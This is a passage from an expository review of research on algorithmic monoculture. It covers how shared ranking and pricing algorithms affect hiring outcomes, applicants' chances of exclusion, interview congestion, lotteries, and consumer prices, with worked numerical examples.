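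### Which rankings have this effect

In the Mallows model, both conditions hold for any number of candidates with any values. They also hold for three candidates ranked by estimates of their values, if the errors in those estimates are independent and follow either a normal distribution or a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

The conditions can fail when there are more candidates. In a calculation with 15 candidates and Laplace errors, Kleinberg and Raghavan found that the firm hiring second did better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate ranking of its own.

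The second condition can fail too. In one counterexample, the candidates are worth 3, 2 and 0. A firm with a more accurate ranking hires the candidate worth 2 more often and the candidate worth 0 less often, but hires the best one just as often. This helps the firm that hires second. The second firm can almost always tell 3 from 0 but confuses 3 with 2 about a quarter of the time, so it is better off when its rival takes the candidate worth 2 than when its rival takes the one worth 0.

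In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, sharing a ranking has no effect. This model fills first place by drawing a name at random, with better candidates more likely to be drawn. It then fills second place with a new draw from the remaining names, and so on. Because the second name on a shared list already comes from a new draw, an independent ranking of the same accuracy adds nothing, and every firm should use the most accurate ranking it can get.

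Whether sharing does harm therefore depends on what kind of mistakes the rankings contain. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn against relying too much on the Mallows model, in which the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on how much the candidates differ. An evaluator in that model is as likely to confuse a brilliant candidate with a hopeless one as to confuse two who are nearly equal, so the loss from sharing can be arbitrarily large.

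They have no general proof for more than two firms, but they found the effect by computation with three firms and four candidates. Each wrongly ordered pair divided a ranking's probability by 2 for the algorithm and by 1.75 for the humans. All three firms adopted the algorithm and got about 0.551 each, compared with 0.552 if all had used humans.

They also computed the best choices between the algorithm and a human evaluator for five firms that hire in a fixed, known order from six candidates. The firm that hires first should always use the algorithm if the algorithm is more accurate. For the other four firms, each of the 16 possible combinations of choices is optimal at some levels of accuracy. A firm may do best with a human evaluator while the firms just before and after it do best with the algorithm.

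### How large the loss is

The largest percentage loss in the paper, about 4%, comes from an example with three candidates, normally distributed errors, and values drawn from a range centered on zero. A negative value means a candidate would produce less than they cost in wages.

Percentage losses like these depend on where zero is set on the scale of value. In the example with Ana, Ben and Carl, each firm loses 0.0057 when both switch from humans to the algorithm, which is 0.5% of 1.241. If any hire costs 1 in wages, the three candidates are worth 1, 0 and −1 to a firm. The firms make the same choices and each still loses 0.0057, but this is now 2.3% of the 0.241 that remains after wages.

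If wages rise to 1.239, each firm makes an average profit of about 0.0025 with human evaluators and an average loss of about 0.0032 with the algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that welfare can be negative at the equilibrium even when a positive outcome was possible. Here, the change from profit to loss makes a very small drop look dramatic. The change also depends on both firms having to hire. Even if both use human evaluators, the firm that hires second gets a candidate worth 1.054 on average, so at a wage of 1.239 it would do better to leave the job vacant.

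### A limit on the loss

Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how large the loss could be if no candidate had a negative value. Kleinberg and colleagues later proved that the price of anarchy is at most 2 in that case. Their model allows any number of firms and rankings. The rankings may be shared or private, and firms may have access to different ones.

Besides non-negative values, the proof requires every ranking to be *stochastically consistent*. This means that for any two candidates and any two places in the ranking, with everyone else's place fixed, the better candidate is at least as likely as the worse one to have the higher place. The Mallows rankings used above meet this requirement, as do rankings based on estimates with independent normal or Laplace errors.

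The proof compares an equilibrium with the best outcome the firms could reach by choosing their rankings differently. It assumes that the firms hire in the same order in both. A firm's *match* is the person it hires in the best outcome. When a firm's turn comes in the equilibrium, its match is either still available or already hired by an earlier firm.

Suppose first that the matches whom earlier firms have hired account for at least half the value of the best outcome. All these people have jobs in the equilibrium too, and no other hire has a negative value, so the equilibrium is worth at least half as much as the best outcome.

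Otherwise, the matches who are still available make up more than half of that value. Suppose one firm alone switches to the ranking it uses in the best outcome. If its match is available, it hires that person or somebody higher on the same list. With consistent rankings, somebody higher on the list is at least as good on average. So the payoffs that each firm would get by switching alone add up to more than half the value of the best outcome. In an equilibrium no firm gains by switching, so the firms' actual payoffs add up to at least as much.

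The claim about the person higher on the list depends on how an earlier firm ranked candidates. In the best outcome, the firm didn't get that person because the earlier firm had already hired them. That hire is a sign that the person is good if the earlier firm used a consistent ranking, but it could be a sign of the opposite if the ranking favored weak candidates.

The bound also holds for firms that choose their rankings at random. It holds on average over time for firms that learn from experience, if in the long run they do at least as well as they would have by always using any single ranking. It holds even if firms may ignore the rankings they receive, as long as all candidates look alike before anyone ranks them, because a firm can then do no better than follow its list.

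The bound allows a market to lose half its achievable value, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that losses can come close to that. In their example, n firms face a huge pool in which one person is worth 1, another slightly less, and everyone else nothing. The firms can choose between two shared rankings. The "star" ranking always puts the best person first and everyone else in random order. The "shortlist" ranking always puts both valuable people somewhere in the first n places.

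If all the firms use the shortlist ranking, they hire everyone on the shortlist, and their hires are worth almost 2 in total. If they all use the star ranking, one firm hires the best person and the others almost certainly hire nobody of value, so the total is about 1. Everyone using the star ranking is still an equilibrium when there are many firms. Each of the n firms has a 1-in-n chance of hiring the best person, and a firm that switched to the shortlist ranking would have about the same chance of hiring the other valuable person, who is worth less.

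The firms share a single ranking in both outcomes of this example, so the bound also covers losses that don't come from monoculture. Losses are far smaller in more ordinary examples. With Ana, Ben and Carl, the best total is 2.505 and the equilibrium total is 2.472, a price of anarchy of about 1.01.

### When the limit doesn't apply

Without consistent rankings, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. Kleinberg and colleagues' construction for three firms has six candidates worth 6, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0. The shared ranking lists the candidate worth 3 first, then the two worth 0. Each firm's private ranking starts with the candidates worth 1, 2 and 6, in that order.

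If all three firms use their private rankings, they hire people worth 9 in total. If they all use the shared one, the total is 3. But a firm expects the same value from either ranking, whatever its rivals do: 3 if both rivals use private rankings, 1.5 if one does, and 1 if neither does. Reducing the values 6, 2 and 1 slightly makes the shared ranking the better choice in every case, so all three firms adopt it and hire people worth about a third of the best possible total. Kleinberg and colleagues call the example unrealistic because the private rankings always put a worse candidate above a better one.

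Real rankings may break the rule less severely, for instance because of bias against a group of applicants. Suppose that the right order of any two candidates is always at least 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong order. The limit then becomes

1 + 1/(1 − δ)².

If δ is 0, this gives 2 again. It rises to about 2.6 if δ is 0.2, and to 5 if δ is 0.5.

The limit also doesn't apply if some candidates have negative values. In the first case of the proof, the people whom the firms hire in both outcomes may be worth a lot, while the others they hire in the equilibrium bring the total down. The limit therefore doesn't contradict the cases in which Kleinberg and Raghavan found negative welfare. If wages are 1.239 in the example with Ana, Ben and Carl, the best total is about 0.027 and the equilibrium total is about −0.006, so the ratio of the two doesn't measure the size of the loss.

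### When firms interview the same people

In these models the firms hire one after another, so two firms never compete for the same person at the same moment. In practice they often do, and some may then fail to hire anyone. Hedden and Raghavan mention this congestion as an exception to their argument that a shared algorithm does not increase the number of people without jobs. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2026) examines how much of their losses firms can recover by choosing more carefully whom to interview.

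In their model, a shared algorithm scores each applicant by the probability that the applicant will pass an interview. Each firm can interview only a limited share of the applicants and makes an offer to everyone who passes. Applicants with several offers choose one at random. All hires are worth the same to a firm, so welfare is the number of people who get a job, and firms and applicants gain or lose together.

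In one of their examples, two firms can each interview 20% of the applicants. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that anyone who would pass one firm's interview would pass the other's. If both firms interview the top 200, whose average score is 0.9, 180 people get jobs.

The firms can do better by interviewing different applicants. An applicant whom both firms interview is worth at most half a hire to each, because an applicant with two offers is equally likely to choose either. An applicant with a score of 0.6 whom only one firm interviews is worth 0.6 of a hire to that firm. In equilibrium, the firms therefore divide the top 400 applicants between them, and 320 people get jobs. A firm might interview the best and third-best tenths of applicants but skip the second-best because its rival is interviewing them.

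If each firm can interview 350 people, the firms' interview lists partly overlap again. In one equilibrium, both firms interview the top 133 applicants, because half a chance of hiring one of them is better than an unshared chance of hiring someone with a score below 0.43. About 406 people get jobs, compared with 289 if both firms interviewed the top 350 and 455 if a central planner gave each of the top 700 one interview.

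Baek and colleagues find that strategic choice helps most when many firms can each interview only a few people. With N firms and very small interview capacities, about N times as many people get jobs in equilibrium as when every firm interviews the top applicants. If each firm can interview 20% of the applicants and the number of firms grows without limit, the ratio of jobs filled in the two cases approaches 5 when an applicant's interview outcomes at different firms are independent. It approaches about 2.8 when an applicant's outcome is the same at every firm and scores are spread evenly. In every case they computed, a central planner could improve on the equilibrium by less than 15%.

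Baek and colleagues don't ask whether firms would be better off without the shared algorithm, but their assumptions allow a simple comparison. Suppose three firms have no scores, and each interviews 200 of the 1,000 applicants at random. About 488 people get at least one interview, and half of them, 244, get a job. If the firms then receive accurate scores and all interview the top 200, only 180 people get a job. With two firms, the two methods give the same result. So accurate scores can reduce the number of hires if three or more firms follow them without considering what the others are doing.

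*Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025), which Baek and colleagues cite, shows that a more accurate algorithm can also lower welfare for a single employer if better candidates are less likely to be available.

Firms could reach the better outcome quite easily if they knew one another's plans. When interview capacities are small, the firms only need to choose in turn, each making the best choice given the earlier firms' choices. But a firm usually doesn't know how many others are interviewing an applicant, and this is hard to learn from experience. Suppose a firm hires 10% of the people it interviews from one group and 15% from another. To have an 80% chance of seeing more hires from the second group, it must interview 80 people from each. For a 95% chance, it must interview 254 from each, and its rivals may be changing their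 own choices in the meantime.

Real firms can also return to the pool for a second round of interviews, which would relieve some of the congestion, but the model leaves this out. Baek and colleagues recommend that hiring platforms tell each firm how much competition there is for an applicant. They expect that firms without this information will keep interviewing the applicants with the highest scores.

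## Theory: what a shared algorithm does to applicants

An applicant rejected by one employer can usually try another. But if all the employers use the same algorithm, they may all reject the same person for the same reason. In 2022, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman based a five-step argument against shared algorithms on this possibility.

1. Every algorithm misjudges some qualified people, sometimes because of accidental patterns in its training data.
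2. A single firm that rejects someone by such a mistake does not wrong them, because firms owe applicants no general duty to choose well.
3. When many firms use the same algorithm, or train their own on the same data, they make the same mistakes, and a person they misjudge has nowhere else to go. This is *systemic exclusion*, the rejection of one person by every firm in a market.
4. Exclusion from a whole area of life, such as work or credit, is a serious harm and needs a justification.
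5. A mistaken algorithm provides none, since it doesn't even serve the firms that use it. An accurate one does serve them, but that may not justify so large a harm.

The argument doesn't depend on discrimination. The excluded people may have nothing in common, and the algorithm may pass the usual tests of fairness between groups.

### If the number of jobs is fixed

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) challenged the third step, and Hedden and Raghavan took the challenge further. A firm can still hire another firm's runner-up, and if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants end up without one under monoculture as under *polyculture*, where firms use different algorithms.

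Hedden and Raghavan illustrate this with three candidates and two firms that hire one person each, in turn. The candidates are again Ana, Ben and Carl, but every ranking is now equally likely. A shared algorithm can rank them in six ways, and Carl misses out in the two that put him last. Two separate algorithms can produce 36 pairs of rankings. Carl misses out if the first firm's algorithm puts Ana on top and the second firm's puts Ben above Carl, which happens in 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. He also misses out in the 6 pairs where Ana and Ben swap roles. His risk is therefore 2/6 with a shared algorithm and 12/36 with separate ones, or one third either way.

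With separate algorithms, Carl can miss out even if they don't both put him last. Both put him last in only 4 of those 12 pairs. He also misses out when he comes second on both lists and the two firms have different favourites.

However, the shared algorithm changes who ends up without a job. In the previous section's example, Ana was the best candidate and Carl the worst, and the algorithm was slightly more accurate than the firms' human evaluators. The probabilities in that example also determine how often each candidate ends up without a job.

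| Chance of going without a job | Ana | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm uses its own evaluator | 11.6% | 28.6% | 59.9% |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 12.7% | 27.5% | 59.8% |

One of the three applicants always misses out. Ana misses out slightly more often with the shared algorithm, although it is better than either evaluator at recognising her.

### Where this reply fails

The reply works only when opportunities are limited in number and one person can't take several of them. Hedden and Raghavan point out that it fails for film awards, because one actor could win them all if every jury used the same ranking.

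In hiring, the reply also fails if firms accept everyone above a fixed score. Firms with a set number of jobs to fill are unlikely to do this in final decisions, but screening can work this way. The vendor studied in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* recommended applicants who scored above 0.5 and used some models for several companies, so being rejected by one company could mean being rejected by another.

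How much this matters depends on what passing a screen is worth. In an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel counts applicants as having had a chance at a job only if a human considers their application. Hedden and Raghavan object that a sports team that misses the playoffs still began the season with a chance of winning the championship. They grant that an interview gives applicants practice and that reaching one can build their confidence, but they think a system that screens in more people is hardly better unless it changes who gets jobs.

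The reply fails too if firms all pursue the same applicants and leave posts empty, as in the interview model of Baek and colleagues.

Another exception arises when every available algorithm ranks all the members of some group at the bottom, but the group differs from one algorithm to another. A shared algorithm may then leave a whole group without jobs, while under polyculture some members of every group may still find work. If no algorithm is so extreme, a whole group is more likely to be left without jobs under polyculture, because separate algorithms can still exclude all its members by chance.

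But whole-group exclusion is a narrow test. If 100 people in ten groups of ten compete for 90 jobs and all rankings are equally likely, a given group gets no jobs about once in 17 trillion cases under either system. A shared bias that deprived a group of a fifth of its jobs would be a far more realistic worry. Peng and Garg acknowledge that their results don't address biases that monoculture spreads, though Hedden and Raghavan point out that bias may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined effects of many.

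People may also mind missing out every year more than missing out once, and polyculture can exclude the same person repeatedly. Suppose two firms have one job each, and one ranks the candidates Ana, Ben, Carl while the other ranks them Carl, Ben, Ana. Ben misses out, and he misses out again if both firms reverse their rankings the next year. If the firms shared a single ranking, reversing it would give a job to the person who had been at the bottom. Polyculture can also make exclusion more persistent if it identifies the best candidates more reliably, because weaker candidates are then hired by mistake less often.

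### A market with many firms

Peng and Garg's model shows when polyculture is more reliable and what this means for applicants. Each applicant has a true value v, but firms see only a score equal to v plus a random error X. Under monoculture, all m firms see the same score for an applicant, while under polyculture each firm's error is independent. Applicants' preferences among firms vary at random, and there are fewer jobs than applicants. The outcome is a *stable matching*, in which no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they have.

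In this model, all firms end up with the same cut-off score, P. They make offers to everyone above it, and applicants accept the offer they like best. An applicant gets a job if

v + X > P under monoculture, or

v + max(X₁, …, Xₘ) > P under polyculture.

The cut-off is higher under polyculture, because each applicant has m chances to clear it but the number of jobs is the same.

Suppose 25 firms together have jobs for half the applicants, values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and errors are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, as in some of Peng and Garg's simulations. Their formulas give a cut-off of 0.5 under monoculture and about 0.96 under polyculture, and the following chances for applicants.

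| Applicant's value | Monoculture: any job | Polyculture: any job | Polyculture: first-choice job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | almost 100% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 98% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 62% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The model's first prediction is that firms hire worse people under monoculture. In this example, the average hire is worth 0.667 under monoculture and 0.749 under polyculture, and the best possible average is 0.75. Polyculture does better because an applicant's highest score out of 25 distinguishes strong from weak candidates much more reliably than a single score does. As the number of firms grows, polyculture comes to select only the best applicants, however inaccurate each firm's own judgment is. With enough firms, it therefore beats any shared algorithm that makes mistakes, even one far more accurate than the firms' separate algorithms. Kleinberg and Raghavan's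 theorem for two firms shows the same kind of loss on a much smaller scale.

This result requires very large errors to be rare (the tail of the error distribution must be thinner than an exponential one). Hedden and Raghavan cite later work in which Peng and Garg prove the opposite for heavy-tailed errors. With such errors, an applicant's highest score mostly reflects one very large overestimate, so polyculture approaches a random draw. The result also requires errors to be independent, which Hedden and Raghavan consider implausible because hiring managers everywhere tend to overrate attractive people and different algorithms learn from overlapping data.

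Firms in the model can't choose their algorithm either. Hedden and Raghavan argue that real firms would seek better information if it were profitable, and they cite the limit on the price of anarchy as evidence that the damage would be modest. But that limit still permits large losses, and it applies to the quality of hires, not applicants' welfare.

The second prediction favors monoculture. Under monoculture, a person who clears the shared cut-off gets offers from every firm, so everyone who finds a job gets their first choice. In the example, half of all applicants get their first choice under monoculture, but only about one in seven does under polyculture. An applicant worth 0.6 has a 60% chance of their first choice and a 40% chance of no job under monoculture, while polyculture makes them nearly certain of a job, though usually not their first choice. Cautious applicants may prefer polyculture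 and others monoculture. Applicants worth 0.4 clearly do better under monoculture, because they get some of the jobs that would otherwise go to stronger candidates.

Research on school admissions supports this prediction. When schools break ties by lottery, more pupils get their first choice if each pupil has one number for all schools than if each school runs its own lottery. Hedden and Raghavan add that an applicant with several offers may be able to bargain for higher pay.

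The comparison assumes that the shared and separate scores are equally accurate. If the separate scores were nearly perfect and the shared one poor, the best applicants would get their first choice more often under polyculture. Peng and Garg also ran simulations with ten firms in which applicants tended to like the same employers. Fewer applicants got their first choice under either system, but those who found jobs still got firms they liked better under monoculture than under polyculture.

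The third prediction is that the number of applications matters less under monoculture. Every firm sees the same score, so an applicant gains nothing by applying to more than their favourite firm. Under polyculture, each application is another chance that a firm will overrate the applicant. In the example, if everybody else applied to all 25 firms, an applicant worth 0.6 would have a 98% chance of a job by doing the same, but only 53% by applying to five.

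This advantage often goes to people who are already better off. American college applications cost up to $100 each in 2022–23, and students who sent 15 or more through the Common App, a shared application service, were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school. So the second chances that Creel and Hellman want to protect are most useful to people who can afford many applications. Unequal numbers of applications also reduce the quality of hires under polyculture, since a weaker candidate who applies widely can displace a stronger one who doesn't.

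### Effort and gaming

Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether monoculture makes effort pointless. A rejected applicant can normally improve an application before trying the next firm, but this doesn't help if every other firm uses the first firm's score. They regard this as a caricature, because a reasonable algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work. But the vendor in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* kept applicants' results on its assessment games and reused them for any further application within 330 days.

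The opposite worry is that everyone will learn to game a single shared algorithm. When firms use different algorithms, a trick that works on one may fail on the others, while real improvement should raise an applicant's score on all of them. Sharing one algorithm therefore makes tricks more rewarding. But even under polyculture, an applicant can pick one firm and game its algorithm.

Monoculture can also change which applicants benefit from extra effort. Suppose half of all colleges accept only one admissions test and the rest accept only another. A student with the time and money to prepare for both can compete in two separate pools. If every college then accepts either test, students can pick the one that suits them and apply anywhere, but preparing for both gives less of an advantage. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that such effects sometimes favor monoculture and sometimes polyculture,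 and give no general reason to prefer polyculture.

### Giving unfamiliar candidates a try

They take more seriously the risk that a shared algorithm will never discover some good candidates. If the first few recruiters scroll past someone's profile, a hiring platform may rate the person as weak and stop showing the profile, so nobody finds out that the rating was wrong.

In the simplest model, people arrive one after another and choose between two options with unknown success rates. Each person picks whichever option has done better so far, so an unlucky start can make people abandon the better one for good. Under monoculture, everyone shares one record of past results. Under polyculture, the population splits into several groups with separate records. Suppose that, given the evidence everyone starts with, each group has a 20% chance of getting stuck on the worse option. Monoculture then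 fails 20% of the time, while three separate groups all get stuck only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. If at least one group settles on the better option, an observer who sees all the records will eventually know which option is better.

Hedden and Raghavan prove that, if the process runs for long enough, an observer with every record is more likely to identify the better option under polyculture than under monoculture. But each separate group is as likely to get stuck as the whole population is under monoculture, so people choose no better on average until somebody combines the records.

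Hiring forces firms to explore to some extent, because once one firm hires a candidate, the others can't. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates to see if this exploration was enough. Polyculture still outperformed ordinary monoculture, both in the quality of hires and in how well an observer could identify the best candidates afterwards. The simulation assumed that all firms learn how every firm's hires perform. Real firms rarely disclose this information.

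An algorithm can also explore deliberately by favoring candidates about whom it has little information. Hedden and Raghavan cite Li, Raymond and Bergman, who tested such a method on hiring data from a Fortune 500 company. It selected a more diverse group than algorithms that simply took the candidates with the highest estimates, because its estimates for minority candidates were more uncertain. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that users would accept a method that gives up quality now in order to learn, though major platforms already experiment to some extent.

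### Pooling many algorithms into one

Their main defence of monoculture is that the shared algorithm could combine all the separate ones. In Peng and Garg's model, the shared algorithm could give each applicant the highest score that any of the separate algorithms gives. It would then select the same people as polyculture does. Since every firm would use the same ranking, those people would all get their first-choice jobs.

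Averaging the scores can work even better than taking the highest. Hedden and Raghavan simulated markets of 1,000 candidates whose values were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and whose scores had errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. In one version, firms took turns hiring one person each. In the other, each firm had ten jobs and candidates had their own preferences among firms. The averaged ranking selected the best people in both versions and for every number of firms tested. Polyculture came close behind, and a single ordinary algorithm did noticeably worse. Under polyculture, each firm uses its own estimate, whereas the averaged ranking uses all the estimates for every decision. Pooling also produced much better hires than polyculture in the 200-round hiring simulation.

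Hedden and Raghavan themselves doubt that anyone would build such a pooled algorithm. One firm's algorithm might use a personality test and another's might search social media. A central developer would have to collect and process both kinds of data, and each might add too little to justify the work. To pool the judgments of human hiring managers, the developer would have to ask every manager about every candidate, which removes much of the reason for having an algorithm. They expect competition to help, since a firm with new information can hire good people whom the shared algorithm overlooks. But the firm gains by keeping that information to itself, so competition is a reason to expect some polyculture rather than a pooled algorithm.

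Pooling could also entrench the exclusion of some applicants. It is valuable because it removes errors both for and against applicants, but weaker candidates depend on errors in their favor to get hired at all. Any mistake common to all the original algorithms would remain in the average.

### Deciding partly by lottery

As a remedy, Creel and Hellman propose that a firm choose at random, for each decision, among models that are equally accurate overall. Such models can be wrong about different people, so an applicant whom one model misjudges would have a chance with another.

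Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, show why this may not be enough. Suppose ten people, six of them qualified, compete for five places, and a model selects four qualified people and one unqualified person. Sixty possible selections give that result. In their study of healthcare decisions, a set of equally good models produced an unrepresentative subset of the equally good selections. The same people could still lose out repeatedly, and combining the models didn't solve the problem. One cause is that limited or biased data can make every model rate certain qualified people as risky.

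A lottery among the applicants themselves can reach people whom every model underrates. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, base their case partly on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. In that theory, a person has a *claim* to something if fairness requires that they receive it, for instance because of need or merit. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the theory requires a lottery. Broome finds it implausible that a patient with a slightly weaker claim should have no chance, so he proposes a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims. Jain and colleagues add that predictions are uncertain, so a decision-maker who always chooses the highest scores will repeat the same mistakes.

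The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when claims differ widely. Adapting his example, Jain and colleagues imagine a patient with a 1% chance of survival winning a kidney over one with a 99% chance. They therefore also propose a partial lottery. With 250 places for 1,000 people, the top 125 would get places outright, and the next 250 would enter a weighted draw for the other 125. In one set of simulations with more than two decision-makers, this reduced the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by over 20% and lowered expected utility by about 2%. They also tested the idea on Swiss data about who would remain unemployed for at least a year without help. Choosing the people with the highest predicted risk was right about 63% of the time, and the partial lottery reduced this by only 0.8%.

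In these simulations, several decision-makers can select the same person, so the number of applicants left with nothing depends on how much the selections overlap. If three decision-makers each select the same quarter of the applicants, 75% get nothing. If each independently selects a quarter at random, about 42% (0.75³) get nothing. With a fixed number of jobs and one job per person, a lottery changes who misses out but not how many.

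This matters for Creel's later argument, which Hedden and Raghavan report from her manuscript. She argues that excluded people could reasonably reject a system if a feasible, low-cost alternative would reduce exclusion rather than shift it to other people. A lottery for a fixed number of jobs only shifts exclusion, but a lottery for interviews can reduce it, because one person can collect interviews from several firms.

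Hedden and Raghavan object that Broome gives no real argument for weighted lotteries, and that fairness may simply require giving jobs to the people with the strongest claims. Even if Broome is right, they say, polyculture needn't be fairer. If two candidates ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, definitely choosing the first is closer to that ideal than giving each a 50% chance. This is a good objection to relying on the accidental variety of separate algorithms, but a deliberate lottery could give the candidates exactly those chances, and, as Hedden and Raghavan note, a shared algorithm could include one.

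The case for a lottery is therefore stronger when firms choose whom to interview than when they choose whom to hire. A lottery for interviews may even fill more jobs, as random choice did in the previous section's three-firm example.

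## Theory: better predictions about customers, prices and loans

The applicants in the previous section lose out when predictions are wrong, but an accurate prediction can also hurt a customer, because a seller that knows the customer would pay more can charge more. In a competitive market, a rival may also know this and offer the customer a lower price. Economists have found that better information strengthens this competition in some cases and weakens it in others.

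### When better knowledge cuts prices

The classic result, from Thisse and Vives's *On the Strategic Choice of Spatial Price Policy* (1988), favors customers. They studied two firms that sell to customers in different places. Rhodes and Zhou give a simple version. Suppose 100 customers live evenly spaced along a street with a shop at each end. Both shops sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and walking the whole street is as bad for a customer as paying $10. Distance can also stand for taste, with each customer liking one product better than the other.

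If each shop must charge everybody the same price, both charge $10 and each earns $500. If the shops know where everyone lives, they compete for each customer separately. A customer who lives a quarter of the way along the street has a $2.50 walk to the nearer shop and a $7.50 walk to the farther one. The farther shop would cut its price to $0, so the nearer one can charge at most $5. By the same reasoning, a customer next door to a shop pays $10 and one in the middle pays nothing. The average price falls to $5, nobody pays more than before, and each shop's profit falls to $250.

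If only one shop personalises its prices and the other has to announce its single price first, the single-price shop does best to charge $5, which earns it $125 and its rival $562.50. Each shop therefore earns more by personalising, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if neither did. A later paper with the same main title, *On the strategic choice of spatial price policy*, instead lets the personalising firm set its prices first. If customers don't value the product much, there is then also an equilibrium in which both firms keep a single price.

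If tastes are less evenly spread, some customers pay more under personalised prices. Suppose the number of customers rises steadily from each end of the street to the middle. The shops then have more to gain from undercutting each other, so the single price is only $5. Personalised prices average $3.33, but the quarter of customers who live nearest the shops pay more than $5.

### Customers with only one seller

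In these examples, everyone buys. Rhodes and Zhou's finding that customers can lose applies to markets where many people wouldn't buy if everyone were charged the same price. Suppose a customer values product A at $10 and product B at $8, and each costs $6 to make. B's seller will cut its price to as little as $6, which would leave the customer $2 better off, so A's seller can charge at most $8. If each product costs $9 to make, B's seller can't profitably sell to this customer, and A's seller can charge $10.

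Higher costs also affect customers who still have two possible sellers. These customers bear the whole increase under personalised pricing, whereas firms often absorb part of it when they charge everyone a single price.

Rhodes and Zhou calculate that, with two sellers, personalised pricing leaves customers as a group worse off if a single price would exclude more than about 18%, 24% or 29% of them, depending on which of three common distributions of tastes is assumed. Total welfare still rises, because personalised prices bring in people who couldn't afford the single price, but the firms' profits rise by more than total welfare does.

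### Sellers who make the same mistakes

Real sellers can only estimate what a customer would pay. Jo and colleagues model two firms that sell the same product at a fixed list price, each using an algorithm to decide who gets a fixed discount. The following example uses their formulas.

The list price is $30, the discounted price is $10, and the product again costs nothing to make. Of 100 customers, 50 value it at $40 and 50 at $20. Each algorithm classifies 80% of each group correctly, and a firm offers the discount to anyone its algorithm puts in the $20 group. Most customers who would pay either price take the cheaper offer, but one in eight buys at the list price, perhaps without checking the other firm.

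If the algorithms make independent errors, both firms charge the list price to 32 of the 50 higher-value customers (0.8 × 0.8 × 50). Another 16 get the discount from only one firm, and 2 of these pay $30 anyway. Both firms refuse the discount to only 2 lower-value customers. If the firms use the same algorithm, a customer it misclassifies gets the same offer from both firms.

| | Separate algorithms | Same algorithm |
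|---|---|---|
| Higher-value customers who pay $30 | 34 | 40 |
| Higher-value customers who pay $10 | 16 | 10 |
| Lower-value customers who pay $10 | 48 | 40 |
| Lower-value customers who buy nothing | 2 | 10 |
| Profit of each firm | $830 | $850 |
| Consumer surplus | $1,300 | $1,100 |

*Consumer surplus*, which is what the product is worth to its buyers minus what they pay, falls by $200. Higher payments account for $120 of this, and the other $80 is the loss to the eight extra people who go without. The firms together gain only $40. In both cases, each firm does best by following its algorithm if the other firm does too. Jo and colleagues' proof that correlated errors hurt consumers applies whenever this is true.

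In this example, consumers also lose if accuracy improves without any correlation between the algorithms' errors. If separate algorithms were right 90% of the time instead of 80%, consumer surplus would fall from $1,300 to $1,162.50, mainly because fewer higher-value customers would get a discount by mistake. With perfect predictions, consumer surplus would be $1,000, and sharing an algorithm would make no difference because there would be no errors.

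This result is the opposite of the one for two shops on a street, in large part because the discount is fixed. A firm that expects its rival to charge $30 can undercut it only by charging $10, which isn't worthwhile when the customer would pay $30. If the firm could charge $29, it would win most of these customers, and its rival would have to respond. The result therefore applies best to firms that hand out standard coupons, as ride-hailing apps do, and less well to firms that can set any price.

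### Whether firms would choose similar algorithms

A firm that charges the list price wants its rival to do the same, because otherwise the rival undercuts it. A firm that offers the discount wants its rival to charge the list price, so that it wins the customer. Sharing an algorithm helps with the first aim and hurts the second. If both algorithms have accuracy a, replacing separate algorithms with a shared one raises each firm's profit per customer by

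½ × a(1 − a) × [θH(1 − 2σ) − L(1 − 2σθ)],

where H and L are the profits from a sale at the list price and at the discount, θ is the share of customers willing to pay the list price, and σ is the share of those customers who would buy at the list price despite having a cheaper offer. In the example this comes to $0.20, or $20 for 100 customers.

Whether firms prefer to share depends on the expression in square brackets, which doesn't contain accuracy, a. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't make firms that prefer separate algorithms switch to a shared one. It only reduces the amount at stake, from $20 to $11.25 if accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. Customers' behavior matters more, because firms in the example prefer to share if σ is below one quarter. Customers who shop around carefully therefore give firms more reason to use the same algorithm.

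In markets with four or five firms, by contrast, Jo and colleagues found that a group sharing one algorithm was stable mainly when the algorithm was right 90% of the time and the list price was far more profitable than the discount. With a less accurate algorithm, a firm has more to gain by leaving the group and undercutting it when the algorithm is wrong.

Firms may even accept a less accurate algorithm in order to share it. Suppose each firm in the example could build its own algorithm that is right 82% of the time. Each would earn about $847, less than the $850 it would earn by sharing the one that is right 80% of the time. Both arrangements are equilibria, however, so a firm that switched to the less accurate algorithm alone would see its profit fall to about $836 until its rival followed. Jo and colleagues suggest that making this costly switch publicly could amount to an invitation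 to collude. US law forbids agreements to fix prices but usually allows firms to behave alike without an agreement.

Jo and colleagues also tested the idea on census data, with algorithms that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. In one test, one firm had data from Texas and another had data from Florida. Each could replace some or all of its data with Californian data in which a quarter of the labels had been altered. When a list-price sale was ten times as profitable as a discounted one, both firms trained entirely on the altered Californian data in equilibrium. The researchers chose the prices and customer behavior, so the test shows that the effect is possible with trained models but not that it is common.

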